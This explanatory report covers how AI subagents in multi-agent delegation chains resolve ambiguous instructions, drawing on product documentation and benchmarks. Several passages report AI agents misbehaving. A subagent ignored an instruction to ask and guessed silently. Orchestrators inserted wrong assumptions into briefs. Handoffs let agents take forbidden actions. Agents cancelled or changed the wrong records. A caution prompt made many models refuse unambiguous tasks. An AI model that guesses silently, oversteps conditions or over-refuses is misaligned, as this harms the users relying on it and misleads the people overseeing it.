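# Resolving ambiguity deep in an AI delegation chain without the human principal

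## How a question arises in a chain of AI agents, and where it can go

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or changing a database, and uses each result to choose the next step. Many agents can also start other agents and give them parts of the task. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these products, wrote in March 2026 that this pattern was widely supported among coding agents.

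The person who sets the task normally talks only to the first agent. Every agent below it works from instructions that another agent wrote. When those instructions are unclear, the agent that notices may be several steps away from the person who could clarify them.

The *human principal* is the person on whose behalf every agent acts. The *orchestrator* is the top agent, which talks to the human and divides the work. When one agent starts another and gives it a task, the first is the *parent agent* and the second is its *subagent*. A subagent can start subagents of its own. The *delegation chain* is the line from the human down through all of these agents.

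### Subagents, briefs and separate contexts

A language model works from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment, including the conversation so far, the files it has read and the output of its tools. Context has a limited size, and a long search can fill it with material that nobody needs afterwards. One remedy is to give the search to a subagent. According to *Subagents*, the documentation for an agent builder from the database company ClickHouse, a subagent runs in its own context with its own tools and returns a compact result, and the parent agent never sees the steps in between.

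The subagent, in turn, cannot see the parent's conversation with the human. It usually starts from a *brief*, the written instructions from its parent, and often has nothing else. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the guide to delegation in the agent Hermes, warns developers of this under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing". As of 23 October 2026, the guide's example of a bad brief was "Fix the error", which means nothing to an agent that never saw the error. Its example of a good brief gave the file, the line, the error message, the function causing the problem, the project's location and the programming language version.

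The good brief works because the parent had all those facts and recognised that the subagent would need them. A parent cannot pass on what the human never told it, and it can easily leave out something that looked irrelevant when it wrote the brief.

### The customer records

We will use one example throughout. A person at a small company tells an assistant, "Clean up the customer records before Friday's mailing." The assistant, acting as orchestrator, handles the mailing itself and tells a data agent to put the customer table in order by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and taking out inactive customers. The data agent starts a subagent for the inactive customers and tells it to find everyone who has ordered nothing for two years and remove them.

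After its query returns a list of names, the subagent has to interpret the word "remove". It could delete the records or move them to an archive, and Friday's mailing would come out the same either way. But deleting them could leave accounts unable to find an old customer's invoices, and archiving them could break a promise the company made to erase such records. The human never said "remove" or "inactive". Agents further up the chain introduced both words as they passed the task down.

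This is an *ambiguity*, which here means a gap in the instructions that leaves open at least two readings that lead to different actions. The instructions also don't specify whether "before Friday" means Thursday noon or Thursday midnight, but the subagent will finish within minutes, so the difference doesn't affect what it does.

Some information can reach the subagent without passing through a brief. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project's standing instruction files into most subagents at startup, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (as of 23 November 2026). If the company had written "archive customer records, never delete them" in such a file, the subagent would probably have its answer. Claude Code also offers a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the parent's whole conversation. A fork of the orchestrator would have the human's original sentence, but that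 would not help here because the sentence leaves open whether to delete or archive.

### When the subagent can ask nobody

In the simplest arrangement, the subagent receives a brief and returns one result, with no exchange in between. A bug report by Nikolay_Kolev in *The Completion Bias*, on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a failure in this arrangement in a build of 8 May 2026. The user had instructed a subagent to stop and ask for the base branch, the version of the code that new work starts from, whenever the prompt did not name one. The subagent instead picked a branch from the repository on its own and finished the task.

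A reply on behalf of Cursor offered two explanations. The subagent might never have run, since the main agent sometimes does the work itself and then never loads the subagent's rules. The reply added that even a subagent that does run "cannot pause to ask you" because it has no channel to the user while it works, so it completes the task by guessing.

The reply suggested two workarounds. The main agent can settle the question before it delegates, or the subagent's instructions can tell it to return at once with the label NEEDS_INPUT and the name of the missing item. In the customer example, the subagent would return its list of names, leave the table untouched and report that it needs a choice between deleting and archiving. In both Cursor and Claude Code, a parent can resume most finished subagents with their earlier work intact, so returning early can serve as a slow way to ask a question.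 But someone has to foresee what will be missing. The suggested instruction names the base branch, while nobody who wrote instructions for the customer job thought of archives.

Nikolay_Kolev later found another workaround, which was to have the subagent ask for the branch first, before it could look at the repository and form assumptions. The user reported that the agent had asked every time since. This is one person's experience, and it is unclear how the question reached the screen. The subagent may have returned it as its result, and the main agent may have passed it on.

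A failure report is a poor substitute for a question unless the developer has planned for questions. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools*, for example, describes a structured failure that a child agent's run can return to its parent, with the status "error", "aborted" or "interrupted", but none of these means that the child is waiting for a decision. Some of Cloudflare's child agents also run headlessly, with no user interface attached. To let one of them use tools in the human's browser, a developer has to route the interaction through the parent or through stored state on the server.

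### Asking the parent

A second arrangement lets the subagent ask its parent a question while the task is still open. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions*, the undated documentation of a software library for building agents, describes the process. The subagent calls a tool named ask_parent with its question, and the task enters a waiting state. The parent replies with a second tool, and the subagent continues from where it stopped.

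How soon the parent sees the question depends on how it started the task. If it is waiting for the result, it must answer before the work can continue. If it has moved on to other work, it sees the question only when it next checks on the task. Vstorm recommends a cap on questions, from one or two for a simple task to between five and ten for exploratory work, so that the two agents do not keep exchanging messages without making progress. It advises a subagent that has used up its questions to proceed on its best judgement or return a partial result, and one that has waited too long to make the most reasonable assumption and state it in the output.

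The guess still happens, but later, and it may leave a written record. The channel also reaches only as far as the parent. The subagent can ask the data agent whether to delete or archive, but the data agent has only its own brief to answer from, and that brief may already have distorted the request. The data agent can answer anyway, or it can act as a *relay*, passing the question up to the orchestrator and the answer back down.

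On 23 November 2026, Claude Code had a similar but looser arrangement. A subagent with the general SendMessage tool can write to the agent that launched it, and it treats messages from that agent as ordinary direction for its task, including corrections partway through. Anthropic does not describe the tool as pausing the sender's work until a reply arrives. In Vstorm's design, that pause prevents the subagent from deleting the records before its question is answered.

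### Reaching the human

Some products give an agent a tool for asking the human questions. Claude Code's is AskUserQuestion, which Anthropic built to make Claude better at asking questions, according to its *Seeing like an agent*. Each call carries one to four questions with two to four options each. In applications built on Anthropic's toolkit, the agent pauses until the application returns the human's answer, however long that takes. Questions in Claude Code also stay open by default until the user responds, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference* of 21 September 2026.

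The orchestrator has this tool, but ordinary subagents do not. Claude Code removes it even if the developer lists it among a subagent's tools, which Anthropic describes as a current limitation. A fork receives exactly its parent's tools, which should include this one, but the limitation covers all subagents started through Claude Code's delegation tool, and forks can be started that way. Anthropic does not say which rule takes precedence.

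In the customer records case, neither the subagent nor the data agent, which is itself a subagent, can question the human. The subagent has to send its question to the data agent, which passes it to the orchestrator, the only one of the three that can put it on the screen. The answer then has to return through the data agent to the subagent.

Permission prompts reach the human by a shorter route. When a background subagent in Claude Code attempts an action that needs approval, the prompt appears in the human's main session with the subagent's name. If the subagent tried to delete the records, the human might well see a request to run that command. But by then the subagent has already chosen deletion, and the prompt asks for approval without mentioning that archiving was the alternative. A prompt to archive the records would have looked just as routine. The human may also see no prompt at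 all, because by September 2026 Claude Code started sessions on several paid plans in a mode where an automatic classifier decides most such requests. The human can also open the subagent's transcript and type instructions to it, but this helps only if they already suspect a problem.

Sources disagree on whether Cursor's subagents can ask the user questions. *Cursor Adds Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation* (2026), a February release summary on an aggregator site, says custom subagents can use Cursor's question tool if their instructions tell them to. The forum reply about the May build denies that any such channel exists. *Subagents*, Cursor's own documentation as of 30 November 2026, does not mention questions to the user, but it says subagents inherit all tools from the parent, which would fit the February account if the question tool is one of them. Until Cursor clarifies this, a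 developer would be wise to test the feature before relying on it.

HexDocs' *Subagents*, the documentation of a third-party toolkit, lists five basic tools for managing agents in OpenAI's coding agent Codex: spawn, send input, resume, wait and close. Judging by their names, all five let a parent agent manage its children, and none lets a child pass a question upward. A Codex user may not even know that a subagent exists. Before version 0.142, Codex started subagents only when the user's prompt called for them, but *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, June 2026) describes a new "proactive" setting that lets it delegate without being told.

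Products also differ in how long a chain they allow. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a configurable depth limit for Codex, with the main session at level 0, and an example configuration from OpenAI sets the limit to 1. The customer chain could not form under that setting, because the data agent would have to do the subagent's work itself. Cursor allows just enough depth for the chain, and Claude Code allows one more layer.

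| Product | Date of the information | Layers of agents below the orchestrator | Where a subagent's question can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 23 November 2026 | Three by default, adjustable | To the parent by message or early return; to the human only by relay (forks unclear) |
| Cursor, from Cursor | 30 November 2026 | Two | To the parent by early return; accounts conflict on the human |
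| Codex, from OpenAI | 2026, exact date not given | Adjustable; one in OpenAI's example | No upward question tool among the five that HexDocs lists |
| Agent builder, from ClickHouse | Undated, beta feature | Five | Only the final answer goes up |
| Agent library, from Vstorm | Undated | Not given | To the parent, with a pause for the answer |

These entries will go out of date quickly. On 28 March 2026 Cursor still described nested subagents as unsupported. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counted 203 pages in Claude Code's documentation index on 12 November 2026 and found that Anthropic had added 41 and removed 29 since late August.

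### Questions between systems from different makers

When a chain crosses from one company's software into another's, the question needs a format that both sides understand. Two open protocols provide one. One of them is Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 for communication between agents. It includes a task state called "input-required". An agent that cannot continue puts its task into this state, and the agent that assigned the task is supposed to supply the missing input. The protocol does not require the input to come from a human. In the customer example, the data agent could answer "archive" on its own authority, and the subagent could not tell that answer from one the human gave.

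The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, added "elicitation" in its June 2025 revision. This lets a tool's server request information from the human user in the middle of an operation. The request goes to the application that runs the agent, and the application is meant to show it to the user, who can fill it in, decline or cancel. A customer database that supported elicitation could send the question "delete or archive?" when the subagent's command arrived. This works if a person is using the application, but a subagent that runs headlessly has nobody to show the request to unless its developers have connected it to the human's screen some other way.

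### Guess, ask the parent, or reach the human

Whatever the product, the subagent with its list of inactive customers has three options, though the software may close one or two of them.

The agent can guess. If it deletes the records and reports that it has removed the inactive customers, it has made a *silent guess*, meaning that it acted on one reading and the human never learned there were others. The agents could make the guess less silent by keeping an *assumption log*, a record for the human of the readings they chose and what depends on each.

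The agent with the question can ask its parent, the data agent, which requires nothing from the human and may get an answer within seconds. The data agent may then answer, with or without good grounds, or relay the question. Passing a question up the chain is called *escalation*.

The question can also go all the way up to the human, which is *full escalation*. This lets the person whose records they are make the choice, but it takes their time and breaks their concentration. That is the *interruption cost*, and it comes on top of any delay to the task while the subagent waits and Friday approaches.

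## Kinds of ambiguity and who holds the answer

The subagent with the list of inactive customers needs to know whether to delete or archive them. Who it should ask depends first on who has the answer, and it can't tell that from the wording of the question.

### What counts as an ambiguity

An ambiguity exists when at least two readings fit everything the agent knows at that moment and lead to different actions. Opening a file can therefore remove an ambiguity or create one.

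An agent that lacks a fact doesn't necessarily face an ambiguity. Before it runs its query, the subagent doesn't know which customers have ordered in the past two years, but its brief covers both those who have and those who haven't, so it only has to look. Instructions can also conflict without being ambiguous. If a standing file contained the instruction "change nothing in the customer table during a mailing week", the subagent could understand both that instruction and its brief but be unable to follow both. Someone would have to withdraw one of them, and explaining the word "remove" would not help. Finally, the agent may understand the task but be unable to do it. A subagent that can only read the table cannot archive anything, however clear its brief is.

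These differences affect how well agents notice that something is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, and the other had a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask. A model got a pair right only if it handled both tasks correctly. On average, models got 61% of pairs right when the problem was a missing or failing tool, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and 33% when the instructions conflicted. Refusing and asking counted equally, so the scores don't show whether the models knew which kind of problem they had.

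### Where the answer lies

The answer to "delete or archive?" may be in the company's documents. If a policy on the shared drive requires old customer records to be archived for seven years, any agent with access to the drive can find it, so sending the question up the chain would waste time.

If there is no such policy, an agent higher up may still know the answer. For example, the human may have told the orchestrator that the accounts department looks up old invoices, and the orchestrator may have left this out of its brief because the job looked like tidying a mailing list. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of loss in tests where models built AI agents for a simulated business user. In one setup, an orchestrator interviewed the user and a coding subagent saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. The exact names of the input and output fields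 were lost along the way in about 10% of builds, though the strongest models did not have this problem.

A subagent could recover a lost field name by asking its parent, but not a requirement that the orchestrator had never obtained. The simulated user gave details only when asked, and even Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, obtained only 65% of the requirements.

Only the human knows some answers. For example, they may want to write to former customers again in the spring, which would make archiving the right choice, but they have told no agent. An agent that knows them well might predict this preference correctly.

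When the ambiguity is about permission, correctly predicting the human's answer is not enough. Suppose a company lets staff delete customer records only with the approval of one named person, the human in this case. Even if the orchestrator is certain the human would approve, the deletion is unapproved until they do, unless they have already given an agent the authority to decide.

The human may also have no answer yet. They asked for clean records because some emails had bounced, and never considered that anyone would remove customers from the table. To form a view, they need to know what the subagent knows, such as how many records it found and whether invoices depend on them. If they are asked only "delete or archive?", they may give a quick answer that they would take back if they heard about the invoices.

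The subagent sees the same question in all of these situations. It can search the records, but if it finds nothing, it cannot tell whether the orchestrator, the human, or nobody has the answer. A search can also change the kind of question. If the subagent finds a policy of "archive, unless the account owner approves deletion", it can archive without asking anyone but needs the owner's approval to delete.

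### Missing goals, constraints, inputs and context

Researchers have more often sorted gaps by what is missing from the instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, by taking tasks with complete instructions and removing pieces. They distinguish four kinds of missing information:

- The *goal* is what the agent should produce and what counts as finished. "Clean up the customer records" leaves much of this open.
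- A *constraint* is a rule, threshold or method. "Inactive" without "for two years" lacks one.
- An *input* is a data source, file or system, such as which of two customer databases to use.
- *Context* is the background needed to interpret the request, such as the accounts department's use of old records.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reuses part of the benchmark, represents a task as a list of these four components with one left blank.

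To build the variants, Pu and colleagues had a language model mark the removable pieces of each task and give each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* measures whether the task fails if the agent uses the wrong value, and *guessability* measures whether the agent could recover the right one. The two scores give a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A required file name that nobody could guess gets 1, and a detail with an obvious default gets 0. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each task and had agents attempt the incomplete version several times.

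The results of these attempts determined each variant's class. A gap is *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed. It is *divergent* if at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended in different states, and *benign* if all of them reached the same successful state. Pu and colleagues threw out variants where the deletion had produced a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can carry out without asking a question.

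The finished benchmark has 285 variants: 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair; and 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use. Of the 285, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

Missing information hurt performance on all three sources, and asking for it recovered some of the loss. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over the four or five models tested on each source. The simulated user in the last column knew the missing details.

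| Source of the tasks | Full instructions | Piece missing, nobody to ask | Piece missing, simulated user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Agents fail on outcome-critical variants partly because those variants were selected for earlier agent failures. Whether a variant is outcome-critical also depends on the agent. Without the missing information, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical code-repair variants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them.

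Vague wording may do more damage than a missing detail. In a side test on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on about 30% of variants when Pu and colleagues deleted a detail and on 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may let it notice that something is missing. The word "remove" in the subagent's brief is vague in this way.

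LHAW cannot show who holds each answer, because its simulated user held all of them. An agent may be able to find a missing input by listing a folder, but a missing budget may be known only to the person paying. The results hint at such a difference. On MCP-Atlas, models working without help succeeded on 75% to 92% of variants with missing context but only 31% to 37% of those with a missing constraint, though only 12 variants lacked context.

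The benchmark also leaves out requests with several valid interpretations that each lead to a complete result. Pu and colleagues call this *semantic ambiguity* and treat it as a separate problem. "Delete or archive?" is closer to semantic ambiguity, since either choice would finish the subagent's job, so LHAW is better evidence about missing details than about the choice in the customer example.

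### When a lookup creates the ambiguity

Instructions can be clear until an agent looks something up. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at the software company Adobe that checks names in a request against a database. When a user asked about "TEST", the assistant found both a dataset and a customer segment with that name and asked which one the user meant. In the customer example, the human might have added "but keep Anna Berg on the list". Every agent would pass this on without hesitation until one searched for the name and found two Anna Bergs.

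Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied how an agent's behaviour depends on what such a search returns. They wrote 16 instructions, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", each of which implied that only one record matched and ended in an action the agent could not undo. They then varied whether a second matching record existed and how the search tool showed it. They ran 36 earlier models from many vendors and, separately, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), with 80 runs per model in each condition.

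The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent went ahead with the action.

| Matching records and what the search returned | Earlier models, average | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Two matches, only the first shown | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Two matches, first shown with a note that others may exist | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
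| Two matches, first shown with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two matches, both shown | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the earlier models cancelled the reservation they were shown even when the tool counted two, although most could report the count correctly when asked about it separately. The three newest models opened the second record every time the tool counted it, and then never cancelled. But when the search gave no sign of a second record, they cancelled almost as often as when only one existed.

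Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could have done better in that last condition without asking in both cases. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. If every permitted lookup gives results with the same distribution in both cases, the agent cannot tell the cases apart, so α₁ = α₂. Telling the agent to be careful lowers both equally.

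Even when the tool can reveal a second record, such a warning can also stop agents from acting when nothing is ambiguous. A prompt line telling agents to ask about multiple matches reduced how often the earlier models acted from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count of two. But with that line, 16 of the 36 models acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched.

The researchers propose that an agent may act only if every claim the action depends on meets one of three conditions: the evidence shows it is true, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. Under this standard, the subagent can find out for itself how many Anna Bergs there are, but it has to ask which one the human meant unless something else it can read shows this.

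A user's remark can also give an agent something to check. In a second set of tasks, users asked for actions such as deleting a folder and added "It is empty", while the tool reported one item inside. Among 27 earlier models that usually acted when the claim was true, the average model went ahead 28% of the time, compared with 67% when the user left the remark out. A parent agent could easily drop such a remark from a brief as unnecessary.

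Zhao and colleagues then added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The benchmark's own lookup returns only the first match. When this was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that returned an account only after the user's street address matched prevented these errors by design. Agents using it completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% without the second customer. This safeguard assumes that users know their street address and give it truthfully.

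In all of these tests, a single agent dealt directly with the user, and Zhao and colleagues did not test questions of ownership or authority. In a delegation chain, the subagent that finds two Anna Bergs has discovered something that no agent above it knew when writing the briefs, so its parent may not have the information to resolve the ambiguity.

### A reading chosen further up

If the data agent had written "delete" instead of "remove" in its brief, the subagent would have had only one reading and no reason to ask. Its instructions would not be ambiguous by the definition above, but the human would still never have chosen between deleting and archiving.

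In a chain, the definition therefore has to apply to both the brief and the task. A brief is ambiguous if the receiving agent can read it in two ways that lead to different actions. The task is ambiguous if two such readings remain after considering the human's own words and everything else they have told any agent in the chain. Here the brief is clear but the task is ambiguous, and the data agent that wrote the brief silently guessed. The reverse happens when a parent agent leaves out something the human said, so that the brief is ambiguous but the task is not.

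*Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied AI search systems in which one model hands queries to another. It found that models sometimes added unsupported information to the queries they delegated. The same problem occurred outside delegation, but a subagent that sees only the query cannot tell which parts came from the user. Counting the questions that subagents ask would miss these cases, because only the model that wrote the query was in a position to ask.

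### When any reading would do

In the opposite case, no invoices depend on the old records, the company has not promised to erase them, and the human would be equally happy with deletion or an archive. The two readings still lead to different actions, so the task is ambiguous, but a silent guess does no harm.

It is more practical to count a gap as an ambiguity whether or not the human cares about the difference, and to treat indifference as one possible answer. If the definition covered only gaps where the human cares, the subagent would have to know the human's preferences before it could tell whether an ambiguity existed. The answer may be in a record, in an earlier remark to the orchestrator, or only in the human's head.

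LHAW's "benign" class does not cover this case, because it contains gaps where agents reliably work out the missing detail and reach the one result the test accepts. One of LHAW's office tasks asks for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue, and a variant leaves out the colour. A person might accept any pale blue, but a test that checks for the original colour code would mark most of them wrong.

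## Whether the parent agent knows the answer

Suppose the subagent has searched the company's records and found no policy on old customers. The easiest next step is to ask the data agent that gave it the job. The reasons for asking are that the data agent is closer to the human, has seen more of the request, and can answer at once. All three are often true, but not all of them make the answer more likely to be right.

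### Nearness, knowledge and speed

A parent agent does not know much more just because it is closer to the human. The data agent is one step closer than its subagent, but it has never communicated with the person whose records these are. It has worked from one instruction, which the orchestrator gave it. It can relay the question, but then the answer comes from somebody else.

The second premise is stronger, because a parent usually has text that its subagent lacks. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research system that works this way. Other designs narrow the gap. The prompt templates in *AOrchestra* (2026) give each subagent the user's original question "for reference", below the parent's instructions. With this template, the subagent in our example would have read "Clean up the customer records before Friday's mailing" and might have noticed that the human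 never asked for anyone's removal. A fork in Claude Code starts with its parent's whole conversation, so the gap disappears.

A parent may also fail to use information it has. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews studies in which models did worse as their context grew, in one case even when the model had found the relevant passage. In the paper's own experiment, a model reconciled a ledger either as one agent that kept its full history or as a series of fresh agents that each did five steps and left a summary for the next. The series did better on tasks of 20, 50 and 100 steps. So an orchestrator that has spent all morning on the mailing may overlook the human's remark about old invoices even if the remark is still in its context.

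A parent agent that is waiting for the result can reply in seconds, which is useful. But an agent that doesn't know what the human wants can reply just as quickly, so the subagent can't judge the answer by how fast it came.

### What an answer can contain

Information theory sets a limit on how much the parent's answer can help. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Let W be what the human wants done with the old records, C the parent's context, including the question it has just received, and A the parent's answer. If the parent knows about this human's wish only through its context, the *data-processing inequality* applies:

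I(W; A) ≤ I(W; C)

In words, the answer cannot carry more information about the wish than the context that produced it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to compare an agent that has the full context with agents that pass each other messages. They prove that, in principle, the full context is always at least as good for predicting the right answer as a message made from it. Someone with the full context could write the same message, apply any prediction method to it, and be right as often as someone who had only the message.

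The parent's training also shapes its answer. A language model has learned, for instance, that companies tend to keep old invoices. But a subagent running on the same model has learned this too, so it gains nothing by asking the parent.

Suppose that 70% of people who give an instruction like this one would want an archive, and that the subagent and the data agent both know this. The subagent should then archive, and it will be right 70% of the time. If the data agent's brief contains nothing more about old records, its answer can't be right more often than that, however confident it sounds. But suppose the human told the orchestrator that the accounts department looks up old invoices, and suppose 95% of people who say so want an archive. An orchestrator that uses the remark will be right 95% of the time, so the subagent would gain 25 percentage points in accuracy if its question went past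 the data agent to the orchestrator.

The inequality does not limit how well an agent uses the information it has. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split the risk of a wrong decision into the smallest risk that any agent could achieve with the available information and the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same material can reduce only the extra risk, and reducing the rest takes new information, such as a record that nobody has opened yet. Under the paper's condition for stopping safely, an agent can be certain of acting correctly only if some action is right in every situation consistent with its information. Neither deleting nor archiving meets that condition here, so the data agent can't become certain by reasoning further about the same information.

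A parent can still help with the second part if it runs on a stronger model than the subagent, because the subagent may have misread its brief and the parent could correct it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an experiment with fifteen models in which a strong model checked a weak one's answers and brought the weak one close to the level of a stronger model. The problems were in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, where the checker could work out the solution, but a stronger model can't work out the human's unstated preference about old records in that way.

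Tran and Kiela claim that, in practice, one agent with the full context should do at least as well as several that pass messages. *PACE* (2026) points out that this holds only when both setups get the same amount of reasoning and the single agent can handle long contexts. In Tran and Kiela's tests on questions that require combining several facts, single agents averaged 39.0% correct when allowed 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), against 37.6% for the main multi-agent design. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29.0% and the multi-agent design 36.4%. The questions concerned facts about the world, so the results support the general argument but don't measure how well a parent agent knows its user.

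### When the brief left something out

Asking the parent works best when the parent received the missing detail but didn't pass it on. This happens often enough to matter. In the agent-building tests by Srivastava and colleagues, for example, the field names went missing this way. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) summarises a larger loss that Li and Wang measured on a benchmark about financial rules. A single agent doing the whole job lost none of the policy facts, but an orchestrator and subagents using a 32-billion-parameter model lost 85%. In both cases the parent had the facts and could have repeated them.

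The subagent has to notice the gap before it can ask, and a badly written brief may hide it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines agents that had recognised a condition blocking some action and then handed the work on. When the next agent received the condition in full, it never took the forbidden action. When the handoff put off the question of who was responsible, the condition stopped working as a block in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. In one example, the handoff turned a missing authorisation into an optional check. An agent that reads such a brief has no reason to ask whether the check was once compulsory.

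Parent agents also add to what the user said. The Cursor user whose base-branch problem appeared earlier described this in a second report, *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents* (2026). The user had typed one sentence approving some work and asking for pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The main agent turned this into a long brief with project history, a list of changed files and a line that began "Branch likely:". According to the user, much of the added material was out of date or wrong and led the subagent to fail or to ignore its own instructions. A reply on the forum explained that Cursor tells the parent to write a highly detailed description because the subagent can't see the user's message.

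The word "likely" marks the branch name as a guess. But asking the parent to confirm the name might not help, because the parent might repeat its guess.

### Why copies of one model guess alike

If the subagent leans towards deletion and the data agent replies "delete", the reply can look like confirmation even if it only repeats the same guess. The two agents may well be the same model. Lan and colleagues describe their subagents as the main agent's model started in fresh contexts, and in *RobotUse* (2026), a subagent reports unresolved issues to a main agent that runs the same model.

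Two copies of a model share everything it learned in training, including its habits in reading vague words. Suppose the model reads "remove" as "delete" in nine runs out of ten. Two separate runs on the same brief will then both choose deletion 81% of the time, whether the human wants deletion or an archive. The subagent can learn about the model's habits from this agreement, but nothing about what the human wants. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes this source of wrong agreement, a stable preference for one answer to a given question, from any further dependence between runs. A delegation chain has an obvious further dependence, because the parent wrote the brief the subagent is reading.

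In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested how much a single model's interpretations of a task vary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 programming tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, sampled several programs for each task, and ran them to see which behaved alike. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

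Richter and Papadakis call it *detrimental semantic collapse* when every sampled program follows the same wrong reading. It affected about 10% of tasks in the original version of MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and more than 50% in some versions that the researchers deliberately made unclear. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. By the researchers' formula, 29 matching samples would give 95% confidence that the model chooses a different reading at most 10% of the time, but wouldn't show which reading the task's author meant.

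Agreement between runs is better evidence on factual questions, where it can reflect something the model learned in training. Training taught the model nothing about what this particular human wants done with these records. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models, and all four were right more often on tasks where their runs were consistent. Hard tasks were an exception. The scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases there as wrong, though about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models made fewer errors when they reasoned before answering, but the remaining errors were more often the same wrong answer.

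Using a different model as the parent helps less than it would if models made their errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Their errors matched more often when both models came from the same company or were both accurate overall.

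Researchers have estimated how many independent votes a panel of language-model judges amounts to. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In its tests, ρ was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By this formula, two judges from one family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families as about 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates 2.18 for a panel of nine. These judges were scoring material that had a correct label, so the figures may not apply to parents and subagents that are guessing at a person's wishes. Still, they suggest that the subagent should count its parent's agreement as much less than a second independent opinion.

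### A test of delegation between copies

*Lost in Delegation*, the November 2026 study of AI search mentioned earlier, shows what happens when a parent fills gaps from its own assumptions. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B on four sets of factual questions: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Each set had separate parts for facts from before and after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends.

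In the single-agent setup, one model searched the web and answered. With *forced delegation*, an orchestrator without web access had to hand each item to a subagent that could search. With *optional delegation*, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. Each subagent was a copy of the orchestrator's model, received only its brief, and returned only a final answer. The table shows the share of items answered correctly, averaged over all models and question sets.

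| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On average, delegation barely lowered scores on old facts and lowered them by about ten percentage points on new ones, but the effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation, while Claude rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Qwen scored higher with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

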